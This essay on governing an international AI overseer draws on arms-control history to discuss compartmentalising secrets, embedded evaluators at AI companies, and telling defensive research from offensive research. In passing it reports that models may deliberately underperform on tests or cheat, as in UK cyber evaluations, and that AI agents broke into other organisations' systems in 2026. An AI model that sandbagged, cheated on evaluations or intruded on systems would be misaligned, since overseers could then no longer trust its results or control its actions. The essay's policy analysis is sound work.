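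The overseer is less likely to fall behind in a race, even with limits on its research, if developers must let it test their models before using them, including internally. Its testers would then see each new generation of models almost as early as the developers do. If developers can refuse, the overseer will fall behind, but giving it a legal right of access would solve that problem more cheaply than building it a frontier laboratory.

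The founders might still want an exception to the ceiling, in case inspectors find evidence of a danger that nobody can assess with smaller models. They could require that the evidence come from outside the laboratory, such as from a seized model or a defector's account, so that researchers could not use their own speculation to justify a larger run. The exception would cover only the assessment of that danger, and the staff would delete the model when they finished.

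## Limiting who inside the overseer learns what

Even with a narrow mandate, an overseer would learn things that most of its members should not know, such as how a particular model could help somebody build a weapon. It could compartmentalize this knowledge, using rules or devices that let only some staff or states learn it. Weapons inspectors and nuclear companies have long done this, and most of their methods could be adapted to AI.

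### Teams from states that already know

In December 2003 Libya agreed to give up its nuclear weapons programme. Its papers included drawings of a 1960s Chinese warhead that Libya had bought from Khan's smuggling network. The IAEA needed to examine the drawings to judge how far Libya had got, but most of its inspectors came from countries without nuclear weapons, and showing them the drawings would have spread the design. The agency therefore used inspectors from countries that already had nuclear weapons. They looked through the papers and sealed them. In January 2004 an American aircraft took the papers to the United States, where they stayed under the agency's seal.

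The agency got its answer without teaching anyone to build a bomb, but the seal protected only one copy. Investigators later found digital plans for a more compact weapon on computers belonging to a Swiss family that had supplied Khan's network, and nobody can be sure who else received them.

The Security Council restricted access in the same way in 2002, which caused more argument. On 7 December Iraq handed over a declaration of roughly 12,000 pages about its weapons programmes, parts of which explained how to make weapons. The five permanent members, which all have nuclear weapons, took complete copies. The ten elected members waited about a week for a much shorter edited version, and one of them, Syria, complained. The editors had also removed the names of foreign companies that had supplied Iraq, because the inspectors wanted those companies to keep talking to them, although the names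 would not help anyone make a bomb. Officials who can withhold dangerous information tend to withhold other information too.

An AI overseer could similarly leave weapons-related tests to national teams. Testing whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon requires questions with secret answers and someone who can recognise a correct answer. A team from a nuclear-armed state could write the questions, run the test and give the overseer only a grade. National institutes already do comparable work on biology. In May 2025, the UK AI Security Institute began testing the safeguards against biological misuse in OpenAI's products, with access to tools the company does not release, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

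This arrangement works less well for biology. Everyone knows which states have nuclear weapons, but no government admits to having biological ones, so no recognised group of states already holds the secrets. For advanced training methods, the group holding the secrets would be the United States and China, and a joint team would pass each country's secrets to the other. The overseer could let each country's team test only its own developers, but the other members would then have to rely on each government to report honestly on its own industry.

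### Products without methods

After Khan's theft, URENCO and its partners found a way to supply centrifuges without revealing how they work. A company that URENCO owns jointly with the French nuclear industry makes the machines, which now enrich uranium at a French plant in the Rhône valley and at URENCO's plant in New Mexico. The company's specialists install the centrifuges, and plant staff feed in uranium gas and draw off the enriched product. The staff never need to open a centrifuge, because the machines run for years without maintenance and operators usually leave broken ones in place.

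France and the United States already had nuclear weapons, so they had little to gain by opening up a centrifuge. A customer with stronger motives might do so. Russia sold centrifuges to China on similar terms from the 1990s, and China later built plants with its own centrifuges. Outsiders can't tell how much it learned from the Russian ones.

With AI, the inspector would be in the customer's position, getting only the model's answers while the developer keeps the weights on its own computers. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 this way before its release in September, through an online connection open for ten business days. The test created no second copy of the weights that could be stolen.

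Some of the most revealing tests involve training the model further, which an inspector cannot do through an ordinary connection. The developer could offer this as a service, running the inspector's training data on its own machines and keeping the altered model. But the developer would then see the data, which might be more sensitive than the model if the test concerned nuclear weapons.

### Instruments that answer yes or no

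Weapons inspectors faced this problem when governments began to discuss dismantling warheads under supervision. An inspector has to confirm that a closed container holds a warhead and not scrap metal, but the owner can't let her measure its radiation freely because the measurements would reveal details of the design.

Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed a solution called an information barrier. Detectors measure the radiation from the container, and a shielded computer compares the readings with thresholds both sides have agreed on. It checks whether the container holds plutonium, whether the plutonium has the composition used in weapons (no more than about one part plutonium-240 to ten parts plutonium-239) and whether the amount exceeds a set mass. The inspector sees only a green or red light for each question. The governments never put the system into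 routine use.

Even a green or red light reveals some information about the mass. If the inspector could change the mass threshold between measurements, she could halve the range of possible masses each time, and ten measurements would narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width. The two sides therefore have to fix the thresholds in advance and count the measurements.

Both sides also have to trust the box. The owner worries that it contains a hidden transmitter, and the inspector worries that it will show green whatever is in the container. From 2007, Britain worked on this problem with Norway, which has no nuclear weapons. They designed a device from fairly simple parts, and in one exercise Norway played the nuclear-armed state and Britain the inspector. One way to check such devices is to build several identical ones and let the inspector choose one to use and another to take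 apart.

Bucknall and colleagues describe a simpler arrangement in the Open Skies Treaty, under which states flew unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. The treaty set in advance how much detail the sensors could record. The observed country could inspect the aircraft before the flight or supply one of its own.

For AI, the equivalent is a secure computer that neither side can open. The developer loads the encrypted weights, the overseer loads the encrypted test, and only the score comes out. The developer never sees the questions, so it cannot train on them, and the overseer never holds the weights. The overseer would have to limit the number of runs to stop the developer from using the scores to choose between versions of its model.

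This works less well for AI than for plutonium, which emits the same radiation whether or not anyone is measuring it. A model may deliberately do badly on a test, or cheat as models did in the UK institute's cyber evaluations, and a device that returned only scores would not reveal either. The secure computer could also run an AI system that reads everything the tested model did and reports anything suspicious, but those reports might be unreliable. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that people who investigated OpenAI's agents after the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face relied heavily on AI for their analysis, and that one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that its output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

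The secure computer is therefore best suited to checks whose results the model cannot influence. It could confirm that the model a company sells is the one it declared, or that a training run used no more compute than the company reported. Testing for dangerous skills requires a person who can look at what the model did.

### Dividing the work

General Groves ran the wartime bomb project on the principle that people should know only what their own jobs required. Tens of thousands of workers at Oak Ridge separated uranium without knowing what it was for. Los Alamos was the exception, because Oppenheimer insisted that its scientists be able to discuss the whole bomb. The spy Klaus Fuchs worked there and could describe the whole plutonium bomb to his courier, whereas a spy in one Oak Ridge building would have known mainly what happened in that building.

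The secrecy at Oak Ridge was itself dangerous. When the physicist Emilio Segrè visited, he found workers handling uranium solution in a way that could have started a chain reaction once the uranium was more enriched. The officers in charge knew roughly how much metal a bomb needed and thought they had far less. They did not know that water slows neutrons, so a much smaller amount in solution can sustain a chain reaction. Richard Feynman, whom Los Alamos sent to fix the problem, later recalled insisting that the plant could not be safe unless its staff understood how it worked.

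An overseer could divide up the design of a dangerous test. Suppose that making a certain pathogen takes four stages. An institute in each of four countries writes and marks the tasks for one stage, and a central office receives only the scores. Suppose also that an amateur succeeds at each stage 50 per cent of the time without the AI model and 80 per cent of the time with it. Each institute sees a moderate improvement, but if the stages are independent, the chance of completing all four rises from about 6 per cent to 41 per cent. The central office can calculate this from the scores without seeing any instructions for making the pathogen.

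Dividing the tests among institutes could still give the overseer a badly wrong answer. If the model suggested a route that skipped the second stage, the institute testing the first stage might not recognise the suggestion, and the one testing the second would never see it. A biologist who knew the whole process would spot it at once. The overseer probably needs one or two such people, and must then decide again which country they should come from. Dividing the work also fails against a large member state with staff in all four institutes, since it can combine what they know.

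### What the embedded evaluators may see

AI companies began their own trial of information compartments in the autumn of 2026. In September, after AI agents from both Anthropic and OpenAI had broken into other organisations' systems, the companies promised access similar to an employee's to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company to study its models and safety practices. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the promise covered training, evaluation and deployment.

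More than a hundred researchers and others soon signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which called for evaluators to have full editorial control and no other significant business with the companies they evaluate. Anthropic's first choice as evaluator, Accenture, already ran a joint business group with Anthropic (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*).

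Anthropic and OpenAI were afraid that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to people familiar with the talks. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. The talks also covered having company staff watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone from being embedded at two companies at once. An overseer that accepted that rule would need a separate team for each developer, and none of its inspectors could compare two companies from first-hand experience.

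On 15 October Anthropic announced terms for METR, the non-profit testing group. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company shows it to evaluators, who publish evidence and conclusions. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, though it can demand redactions in narrow categories. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Other evaluators have less favourable terms. SecureBio, which reviews Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons,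 needs the company's approval to publish.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One of them, Goodfire, will analyse the inner workings of models mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, while the other three are closer to inspectors.

| Evaluator | What it may see | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | internal systems and staff, much as the company's risk teams do | no model architecture, customer data or legally privileged material |
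| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | selected models, some unreleased, with training data, test results and monitoring systems | must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff who are not pre-approved |
| METR, at OpenAI | models and records from the company's largest reinforcement learning run | first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | a handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected safety tests | cannot publish results about internal models |

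These terms fall short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Transluce, whose six-week pilot was due to start in early December, states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the terms might well satisfy the White House accord that the companies signed in September, but not Altman's pledge. Anthropic has gone further, though so far with only one evaluator.

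METR's first results show what information can leave such a compartment. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They interviewed employees and saw measurements from training runs, test results for internal models and forecasts for future ones. METR reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence its staff found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. METR wrote that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

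The arrangement did allow METR to report a finding that was awkward for Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models had been low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

An overseer could copy METR's right to say that something is missing and how much it matters. It could also copy one of Transluce's terms, which gives the full report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and a redacted one to the public. A similar committee drawn from several member states could read material withheld from most members. But the overseer should not let companies decide what counts as secret, as these arrangements do. A treaty could give that decision to a panel from outside the company.

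### Oppenheimer's case for openness

Oppenheimer wanted the atomic agency to have no such compartments. In his 1947 testimony, he asked for "complete and absolute openness" between the agency's laboratories and all others, including about explosives. He argued that an international undertaking had so little chance of keeping secrets that it should plan to teach them instead. He also thought that, in the world the planners had in mind, hiding knowledge of atomic explosives was more dangerous than sharing it.

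He did not explain the second point, but he may have meant that a government that does not know what is possible cannot tell whether the rules protect it and will suspect its neighbours of knowing more. He added that no plan that depended on forbidding inquiry and learning could last.

The claim that secrets will leak seems too strong for small compartments but about right for large ones. The IAEA appears to have kept the Libyan drawings secret, but only a few people handled them, and they came from countries that already had such designs. A laboratory with hundreds of scientists from rival states is much closer to the situation Oppenheimer had in mind. An AI laboratory of that kind might keep its weights secret, but probably not its training methods.

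His second claim depends on the agency's control of nuclear fuel, because nobody could use what they had learned without fuel. Better knowledge has also not greatly reduced how much fuel a bomb needs. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and the US government has since said that 4 kilograms can be enough.

Computer chips are the nearest thing to fuel in AI, but knowledge can make up for a shortage of chips far more than for a shortage of fuel. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100 times as much compute as a cheat could secretly gather. If the overseer's laboratory published methods that halved the compute needed every eight months, roughly the past rate, the cheat could build the model after about four and a half years without obtaining any more chips. The overseer would have to keep lowering its limit to make up for its own publications. Oppenheimer's openness would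 be much safer for methods that do not reduce the compute a dangerous model needs, or if inspectors could account for nearly every chip.

He also told the committee that it is "very hard to give away a secret", because people need weeks of instruction before they can use one. He meant this as a reason to teach actively, but it also suggests that some secrets are partly protected by being hard to teach. The skill of managing a huge training run may be one of these, while weights and the simplest methods need much less explaining.

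His argument is more persuasive for knowledge about danger than for knowledge of how to build things. If the overseer learns that a common training method makes models deceptive, every developer and government should hear about it, because ignorance would leave them exposed, like the workers at Oak Ridge. They should also hear the reasons behind a limit and most of what inspectors know about checking compliance. The decision is harder when a warning also reveals how to build the dangerous capability, as METR's redacted evidence may. A measurement of how much AI speeds up research helps the public judge how worried to be, but it also shows competitors which techniques are working.

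### What the other states must take on trust

When only a few members can see sensitive information, the rest have to rely on them. They may accept this more easily if those few are rivals. In 2002 the elected members of the Security Council could not read Iraq's full weapons declaration, but Russia, China and France could, and all three had reasons to object if the United States misrepresented it. An AI test run jointly by American and Chinese teams would be credible to other countries for the same reason.

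Rivalry between insiders gives no protection when they want the same thing. The nuclear-armed states disagree about much, but none of them wants more countries to have nuclear weapons. If Washington and Beijing jointly announced that a model was too dangerous for other members to use, Brazil or Indonesia could not tell whether the two governments were worried about safety or wanted to keep their lead.

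Outsiders could still test the insiders. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons sends samples from an investigation to at least two laboratories, mixed with control samples whose contents it already knows. An AI overseer could send its weapons team some models whose abilities it already knows, without saying which they are. States outside the compartment could help prepare these models by training them in a harmless skill that is about as hard to detect as the dangerous one. If the team graded these models accurately, outsiders would have some reason to believe its other grades. Accurate grades would show that the team was competent, but they would show that it was honest only if it could not recognise the planted models.

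Some governments will not be satisfied with that and will set up their own testing teams. Those teams would have to work out for themselves some of the methods that the compartment was meant to confine.

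## Telling defensive research from offensive research

Governments without access to a compartment will want to know at least what kind of work is done there. The overseer's easiest answer would be that the work is defensive, meaning that its results help people detect, prevent or withstand a danger and add little to anyone's power to cause it. The founders could require this in the charter. The longest experience with such a requirement comes from biological weapons, because the treaty that bans them makes an exception for protective work.

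### A ban that depends on purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans developing, producing or keeping germs and toxins except in types and quantities justified for protection, disease prevention or other peaceful purposes. A separate clause bans weapons and equipment designed to use them "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". A laboratory may therefore keep a flask of anthrax to test a vaccine, but not to fill a bomb.

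Britain's draft of the treaty, from July 1969, also forbade research aimed at producing the banned agents. In *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*, the arms control researcher Milton Leitenberg recounts that American and Soviet diplomats dropped that provision when they drafted the final text. In November 1969 the United States gave up its own germ weapons and limited itself to defensive work, but the presidential decision still allowed research into "offensive aspects" needed to work out defences.

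Colonel David Huxsoll, who ran the US Army's laboratory for dangerous infections (USAMRIID), gave Congress a clearer test in 1989. He said that early laboratory work looks much the same whatever its aim, but that people making a vaccine then weaken the germ, while people making a weapon strengthen it, grow far more of it and work out how to keep it stable and spread it.

Huxsoll's test is difficult to apply when researchers want to check whether a defence works. To find out whether a vaccine protects against a stronger germ, for example, they have to make that germ.

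### Three secret projects

On 4 September 2001, the New York Times article *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) revealed three secret American projects.

The CIA feared that somebody was selling a Soviet-designed bomblet, a small bomb that releases germs in a fine mist. Its spies could not obtain one, so the agency built a replica without a fuse. It then tested how well the replica spread a harmless substitute for the germs in different atmospheric conditions.

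Pentagon experts built a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from parts that anyone could buy, and tested it with harmless substitutes. They wanted to show how easily a terrorist could do the same. *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* (Brugger, 2001) reported that they apparently also wanted to learn whether such a plant could be detected.

The third project was still a plan. Russian scientists had put genes from a food-poisoning bacterium into anthrax, and in 1997 they published results suggesting that the new strain could defeat Russia's vaccine, at least in hamsters. The Americans asked for a sample and never received one, so the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to make the strain itself and test the American vaccine against it.

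Officials who thought the projects lawful pointed to their purpose. A White House lawyer led a review by several departments that cleared the bomblet. Intelligence officials stressed that it was only a "portion" of a bomb. When the tests ended in 2000, officials debated the projects' legality again and could not agree. A State Department official argued that the treaty forbids building even part of a germ bomb, whatever the reason.

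The wording of the Biological Weapons Convention gives some support to the view that the CIA violated the treaty by building a replica of a Soviet germ bomb. The exception for protective purposes covers germs and toxins but not weapons. The clause on weapons does depend on what a device was "designed" for, so the CIA could answer that it had designed a test object. The ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention* describes the American view that the ban covers items whose design shows that they could have no other use or that they were intended to be capable of the banned use. The replica comes close to that description.

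The anthrax plan had a better legal basis, because a vaccine test is plainly protective. But Alexander Gorbovsky, an official at Russia's munitions agency, said that developing a new strain would violate the ban, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Controversial US Biological Warfare Research* (2001). Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the US arms control agency, called the administration's reading of the treaty a "gross misrepresentation". James Leonard, who had led the US delegation that negotiated the treaty, said the research was "foolish, but not illegal".

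All three projects seem to have had protective aims, so they would probably pass a test of purpose alone. But no outsider had reviewed them. The Pentagon did not tell the White House about the factory, and the agencies relied on their own lawyers. Leitenberg adds that USAMRIID had earlier declined to repeat the anthrax experiment because it might infringe the treaty. An agency with fewer scruples took it up instead. Similarly, if one division of an international overseer declined an experiment, another could take it up.

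### The anthrax letters

Within weeks, somebody mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and senators. Twenty-two people developed anthrax and five died. In February 2010 the Justice Department closed the case, concluding that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at USAMRIID, had acted alone. Ivins had maintained his innocence until he died after an overdose in 2008, without standing trial (Thomas, Cloherty and Ryan, 2011, *Panel Review Questions FBI Theory in Anthrax Attacks After 9/11*).

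Investigators had linked the spores to a flask at USAMRIID labelled RMR-1029. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found that the genetic results were consistent with that flask but did not prove the link. Some of the matching mutations might have arisen independently, a possibility the FBI had not rigorously explored. The reviewers also could not tell whether preparing the spores had taken two or three days or several months, so they could infer little from the powder about its maker's skill. They did not examine the rest of the criminal case, so their doubts do not clear Ivins.

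The letters matter to the design of an overseer even if Ivins was innocent. The spores belonged to the Ames strain, which came from a dead cow in Texas in 1981. USAMRIID received the strain and over the years shared it with laboratories around the world, so the attacker probably started from a research stock. A programme's defensive purpose is little evidence of what each person who works there intends. If an overseer builds a dangerous model to test a defence, a disloyal employee could do as much harm with it as with a model built for attack.

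### A rule that counts

The Chemical Weapons Convention also allows protective research, but it sets numerical limits. Its strictest rules apply to Schedule 1, a list of chemicals that includes nerve agents such as sarin. Under the convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a state may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total at any time, may acquire no more than one tonne in a year, and may use them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes.

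A state must normally do all its production at a single small facility. No reaction vessel there may hold more than 100 litres, and vessels larger than 5 litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total. The state must describe a new facility to the treaty's secretariat at least 180 days before it opens. Inspectors check the vessels and the declared amounts.

The exceptions are stricter for defence than for medicine. A medical or research laboratory may make less than 100 grams a year without declaring anything, but protective work gets no such exemption. A state may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protection at one other facility, which it must declare and open to inspection. The drafters evidently thought protective work was the most likely cover for a weapons programme.

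An inspector can apply these limits without deciding what anybody intends. They work because armies need nerve gas in bulk, so one tonne is enough for testing gas masks but far too little for a war. Russia, for example, declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents, most of them nerve agents. The treaty's members still have to update the list as new agents are developed. In 2019 they added the family of nerve agents used in the Salisbury poisoning, and OPCW (2020) explained which declarations states now had to make.

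A limit in tonnes would not work for germs, because a few spores can grow into any quantity. Model weights pose a similar problem, since one copy can become a thousand within hours. Compute is a closer equivalent of tonnes, but a compute limit would miss further training that can give an existing model a dangerous skill with little compute.

### Rules for making germs more dangerous

American rules on risky pathogen research depend more on the expected result than on the purpose. The government's 2017 framework required extra review before the health department funded work likely to produce a more contagious or deadlier version of a germ that could cause a pandemic. Reviewers had to be satisfied that no safer method would answer the question equally well. The framework exempted work to monitor natural outbreaks or make vaccines, so purpose still mattered somewhat.

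In May 2025 President Trump ordered a suspension of federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" until officials had replaced a broader policy from 2024. The order defines such research by what it could produce, such as a germ that overcomes a vaccine, spreads more easily or brings back an extinct disease. The anthrax strain planned in 2001 seems to fit this definition, even if its purpose was protective. A rule like this is useful for an overseer because a project that gives a model a forbidden skill would need special approval, even if researchers wanted the skill only for a test.

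Such rules depend on reviewers foreseeing the result, which is much easier after someone has already produced it by accident. In 2003, two years after the Australian mousepox results were published, the American researcher Mark Buller used public money to deliberately put the same gene into cowpox, saying that somebody had to explore what terrorists might do. Leitenberg replied that terrorists were decades away from such skill, and that Buller had only provided guidance for anyone who hoped to match him.

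### What an outsider can observe

Leitenberg compared dozens of experiments and concluded that nobody can reliably classify one as defensive or offensive in isolation. Soviet scientists at VECTOR inserted genes from a horse virus that also infects people into vaccinia, the virus in smallpox vaccine. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet programme, said this was preparation for a weapon, while VECTOR's officials said they were making a vaccine. Researchers at USAMRIID used vaccinia in a similar way to make vaccines. In 2001 a German campaign group accused German army scientists of making tularaemia bacteria resistant to antibiotics, but the resistance genes were ordinary laboratory markers that were already in the strain when it arrived from Sweden.

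Inspectors can learn more from a whole site than from a single experiment. A 1993 list by US military medical intelligence compares weapons plants with legitimate ones on about forty features. For example, a weapons plant keeps its air pressure low so that germs stay in, while a drug factory keeps it high so that contaminants stay out. But a laboratory working on deadly diseases shares several of the suspicious features. UN inspectors argued for three years about Al-Hakam, a guarded desert factory that Iraq said made animal feed. They settled the question by gathering many small pieces of evidence, including Iraq's persistent lies about the site.

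These disputes suggest five things to check: how much dangerous material the work produces, how closely it imitates a real weapon, whether the threat already exists, who could use the result, and whether anybody declared the work in advance. Here is how the American projects compare:

| Sign | Bomblet | Germ factory | Anthrax strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | a model for testing | capacity for pounds of germs | a small sample would do |
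| Realism | no fuse, harmless contents | working plant, harmless contents | live, dangerous germ |
| Existing threat | Soviet design, reportedly for sale | feared but not found | published by Russia, no known weapon |
| Who could use the result | defence planners, bomb makers | inspectors, anyone hiding a plant | vaccine testers, anyone who got the strain |
| Declared | no | no | no |

The factory looks the most defensive, because building it mainly produced knowledge of what a hidden plant looks like. The anthrax strain would have done the most harm if it had been lost. Adding up the signs to get a score would be a mistake, because secrecy and danger are separate problems. A declared project can still produce something terrible, and a harmless one can alarm neighbouring countries if they haven't been told about it.

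### Applying the signs to AI

An overseer may want to know whether its containment methods would hold a model that can copy itself onto other computers. Its researchers could start with a model that anyone can download and that already has some of this skill, so a thief would gain little by stealing it. They could also train it only on imitation networks with invented software, which would serve the same purpose as the harmless substitute in the bomblet. This would make the test somewhat less accurate, because a model that recognises an imitation might behave differently, and the skill might still transfer to real networks. If the researchers instead train a model to do what no existing model can, they have made something like the anthrax strain, but with no equivalent of the Russian paper to show that others already have it.

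Finding software flaws to fix them helps both sides, because a company can use the same report to repair a flaw that an attacker could use to break in. The research becomes defensive when the company gets the report first and has time to make the repair. The key measure is the number of unrepaired flaws the overseer keeps to itself, which on average equals the number it finds each week multiplied by the weeks it holds each one. If the overseer finds 20 a week and reports each after two weeks, it holds about 40. If it waits a year, it holds a stockpile of about 1,000 that could be used in attacks.

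The US National Security Agency kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years and used it for spying. Its method for exploiting the flaw leaked, and hackers published it in April 2017. Microsoft had released a fix the month before, but many organisations had not installed it. In May, an attack called WannaCry used the method to lock computers around the world, including those of British hospitals. The overseer's charter should therefore set a deadline for reporting flaws, and inspectors could compare the dates on which the overseer found and reported each one.

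Research on detecting forbidden training looks defensive by nearly every sign. It needs little compute, and a cheat who learned how a detector works could use that knowledge to hide from it but not to build a better model. However, to test a detector properly, the overseer might build a hidden data centre and see whether its own inspectors notice. This would resemble the Nevada factory. It would be best to train only a small, ordinary model there, but records of how the staff bought the chips and disguised the power supply would still be useful to a cheat.

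### Choosing what to develop first

In 2022, Jonas Sandbrink and four colleagues proposed that governments and funders influence the order in which technologies are developed, delaying those that increase a risk and speeding up those that reduce it. They called this differential technology development. A risk-reducing technology may make a dangerous one safer, protect people from it, or serve as a less dangerous substitute. An overseer could apply this by working on training methods whose safeguards are hard to remove, tools for inspectors, and narrow systems that meet a need without a more capable general model.

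The standard objection is that nobody can predict whether a result will help defence or offence. Leitenberg's cases are good evidence for it. In the 1980s Joel Dalrymple of USAMRIID used vaccinia to develop vaccines, and he gave a lecture on this work in a science city near Novosibirsk. Scientists from VECTOR, about 20 kilometres away, attended. If Alibek is right that VECTOR was designing weapons, the lecture may have helped that work. Protection can also make an attack more practical. An army that means to spread a disease would want a vaccine for its own troops, and a reliable way of containing dangerous AI would make it safer for a cheat to build such AI.

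The objection is a strong reason not to sort individual discoveries with confidence, but a weaker reason to reject the policy as a whole. Funders only need to do better than chance across many projects, and some choices are easy. For example, a chip meter is more likely to help inspectors than a faster training method is. In some harder cases, it can help to test how closely a safety score follows general capability.

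The overseer can also choose who gets a result first, even when it cannot predict who would benefit most. If it gives software companies a new flaw-finding tool three months before publishing it, and attackers need another month to learn to use it, defenders get a four-month start. This only helps if defenders can use the time. The developer of a model with public weights, for example, could do very little.

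### When secret defence alarms a rival

A rival that discovers secret defensive work has to guess what other work is being hidden. Officials in Washington told Miller and colleagues that the United States would have protested loudly if a suspect country had carried out the same three projects. In April 2001, before the projects became public, a Chinese foreign ministry official said that defensive germ research "can easily be offensive", and Chinese military writers described American biodefence as a way of keeping a latent weapons capability. Alibek wrote that, until he toured the Americans' old sites in 1991, he believed they were hiding a weapons programme.

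The anthrax strain shows how copying can start when each country can think its own research innocent and the other's suspicious. Russian scientists said their experiment was peaceful, since the two bacteria occur side by side in nature. The CIA hesitated to repeat the experiment because it had no report of anyone turning the strain into a weapon. The Pentagon could not be sure the Russian work was peaceful, so it took over the plan to make the strain. A Russian official then accused the Americans of planning a violation.

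The evidence that such work leads others to build weapons is much weaker. European governments said little in public about the 2001 disclosures, partly because the September 11 attacks came a week later. One European official told Brugger that the disclosures would make it "much easier for others to claim" that their own work was legitimate biodefence. In 2002 a senior official of India's defence research organisation said that his country had tested small amounts of biological agents to develop safeguards, and that no convention forbade this, but he might well have said so without the disclosures. Leitenberg predicted that the growth of American biodefence would revive other states' interest in germ weapons, but acknowledged that he could not yet confirm it.

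Leonard thought doubtful treaty breaches rarely matter unless some government has other reasons to make an issue of them. Many of an AI overseer's member governments would have such reasons, especially during a halt that some of them wanted to leave. If a leak revealed that the overseer had a secret model with forbidden skills, one of these governments could present the model as a rival's weapons project and start its own.

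Officials who opposed open declarations in 2001 argued, reasonably, that a list of defensive projects would show enemies where the United States felt most vulnerable. An overseer could meet much of this concern by announcing that a project exists without explaining how it works. Before a dangerous test, it could tell every member where the work will happen, how much compute it will use, which skill the model will have and when staff will delete the model. A few inspectors could then check the details.

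Some members would still cite the declared project to justify similar work at home, as the European official feared. The treaty would have to explicitly reserve the permission for the overseer, and inspectors would have to treat a national copy of the project as a violation even if the government called it defensive.
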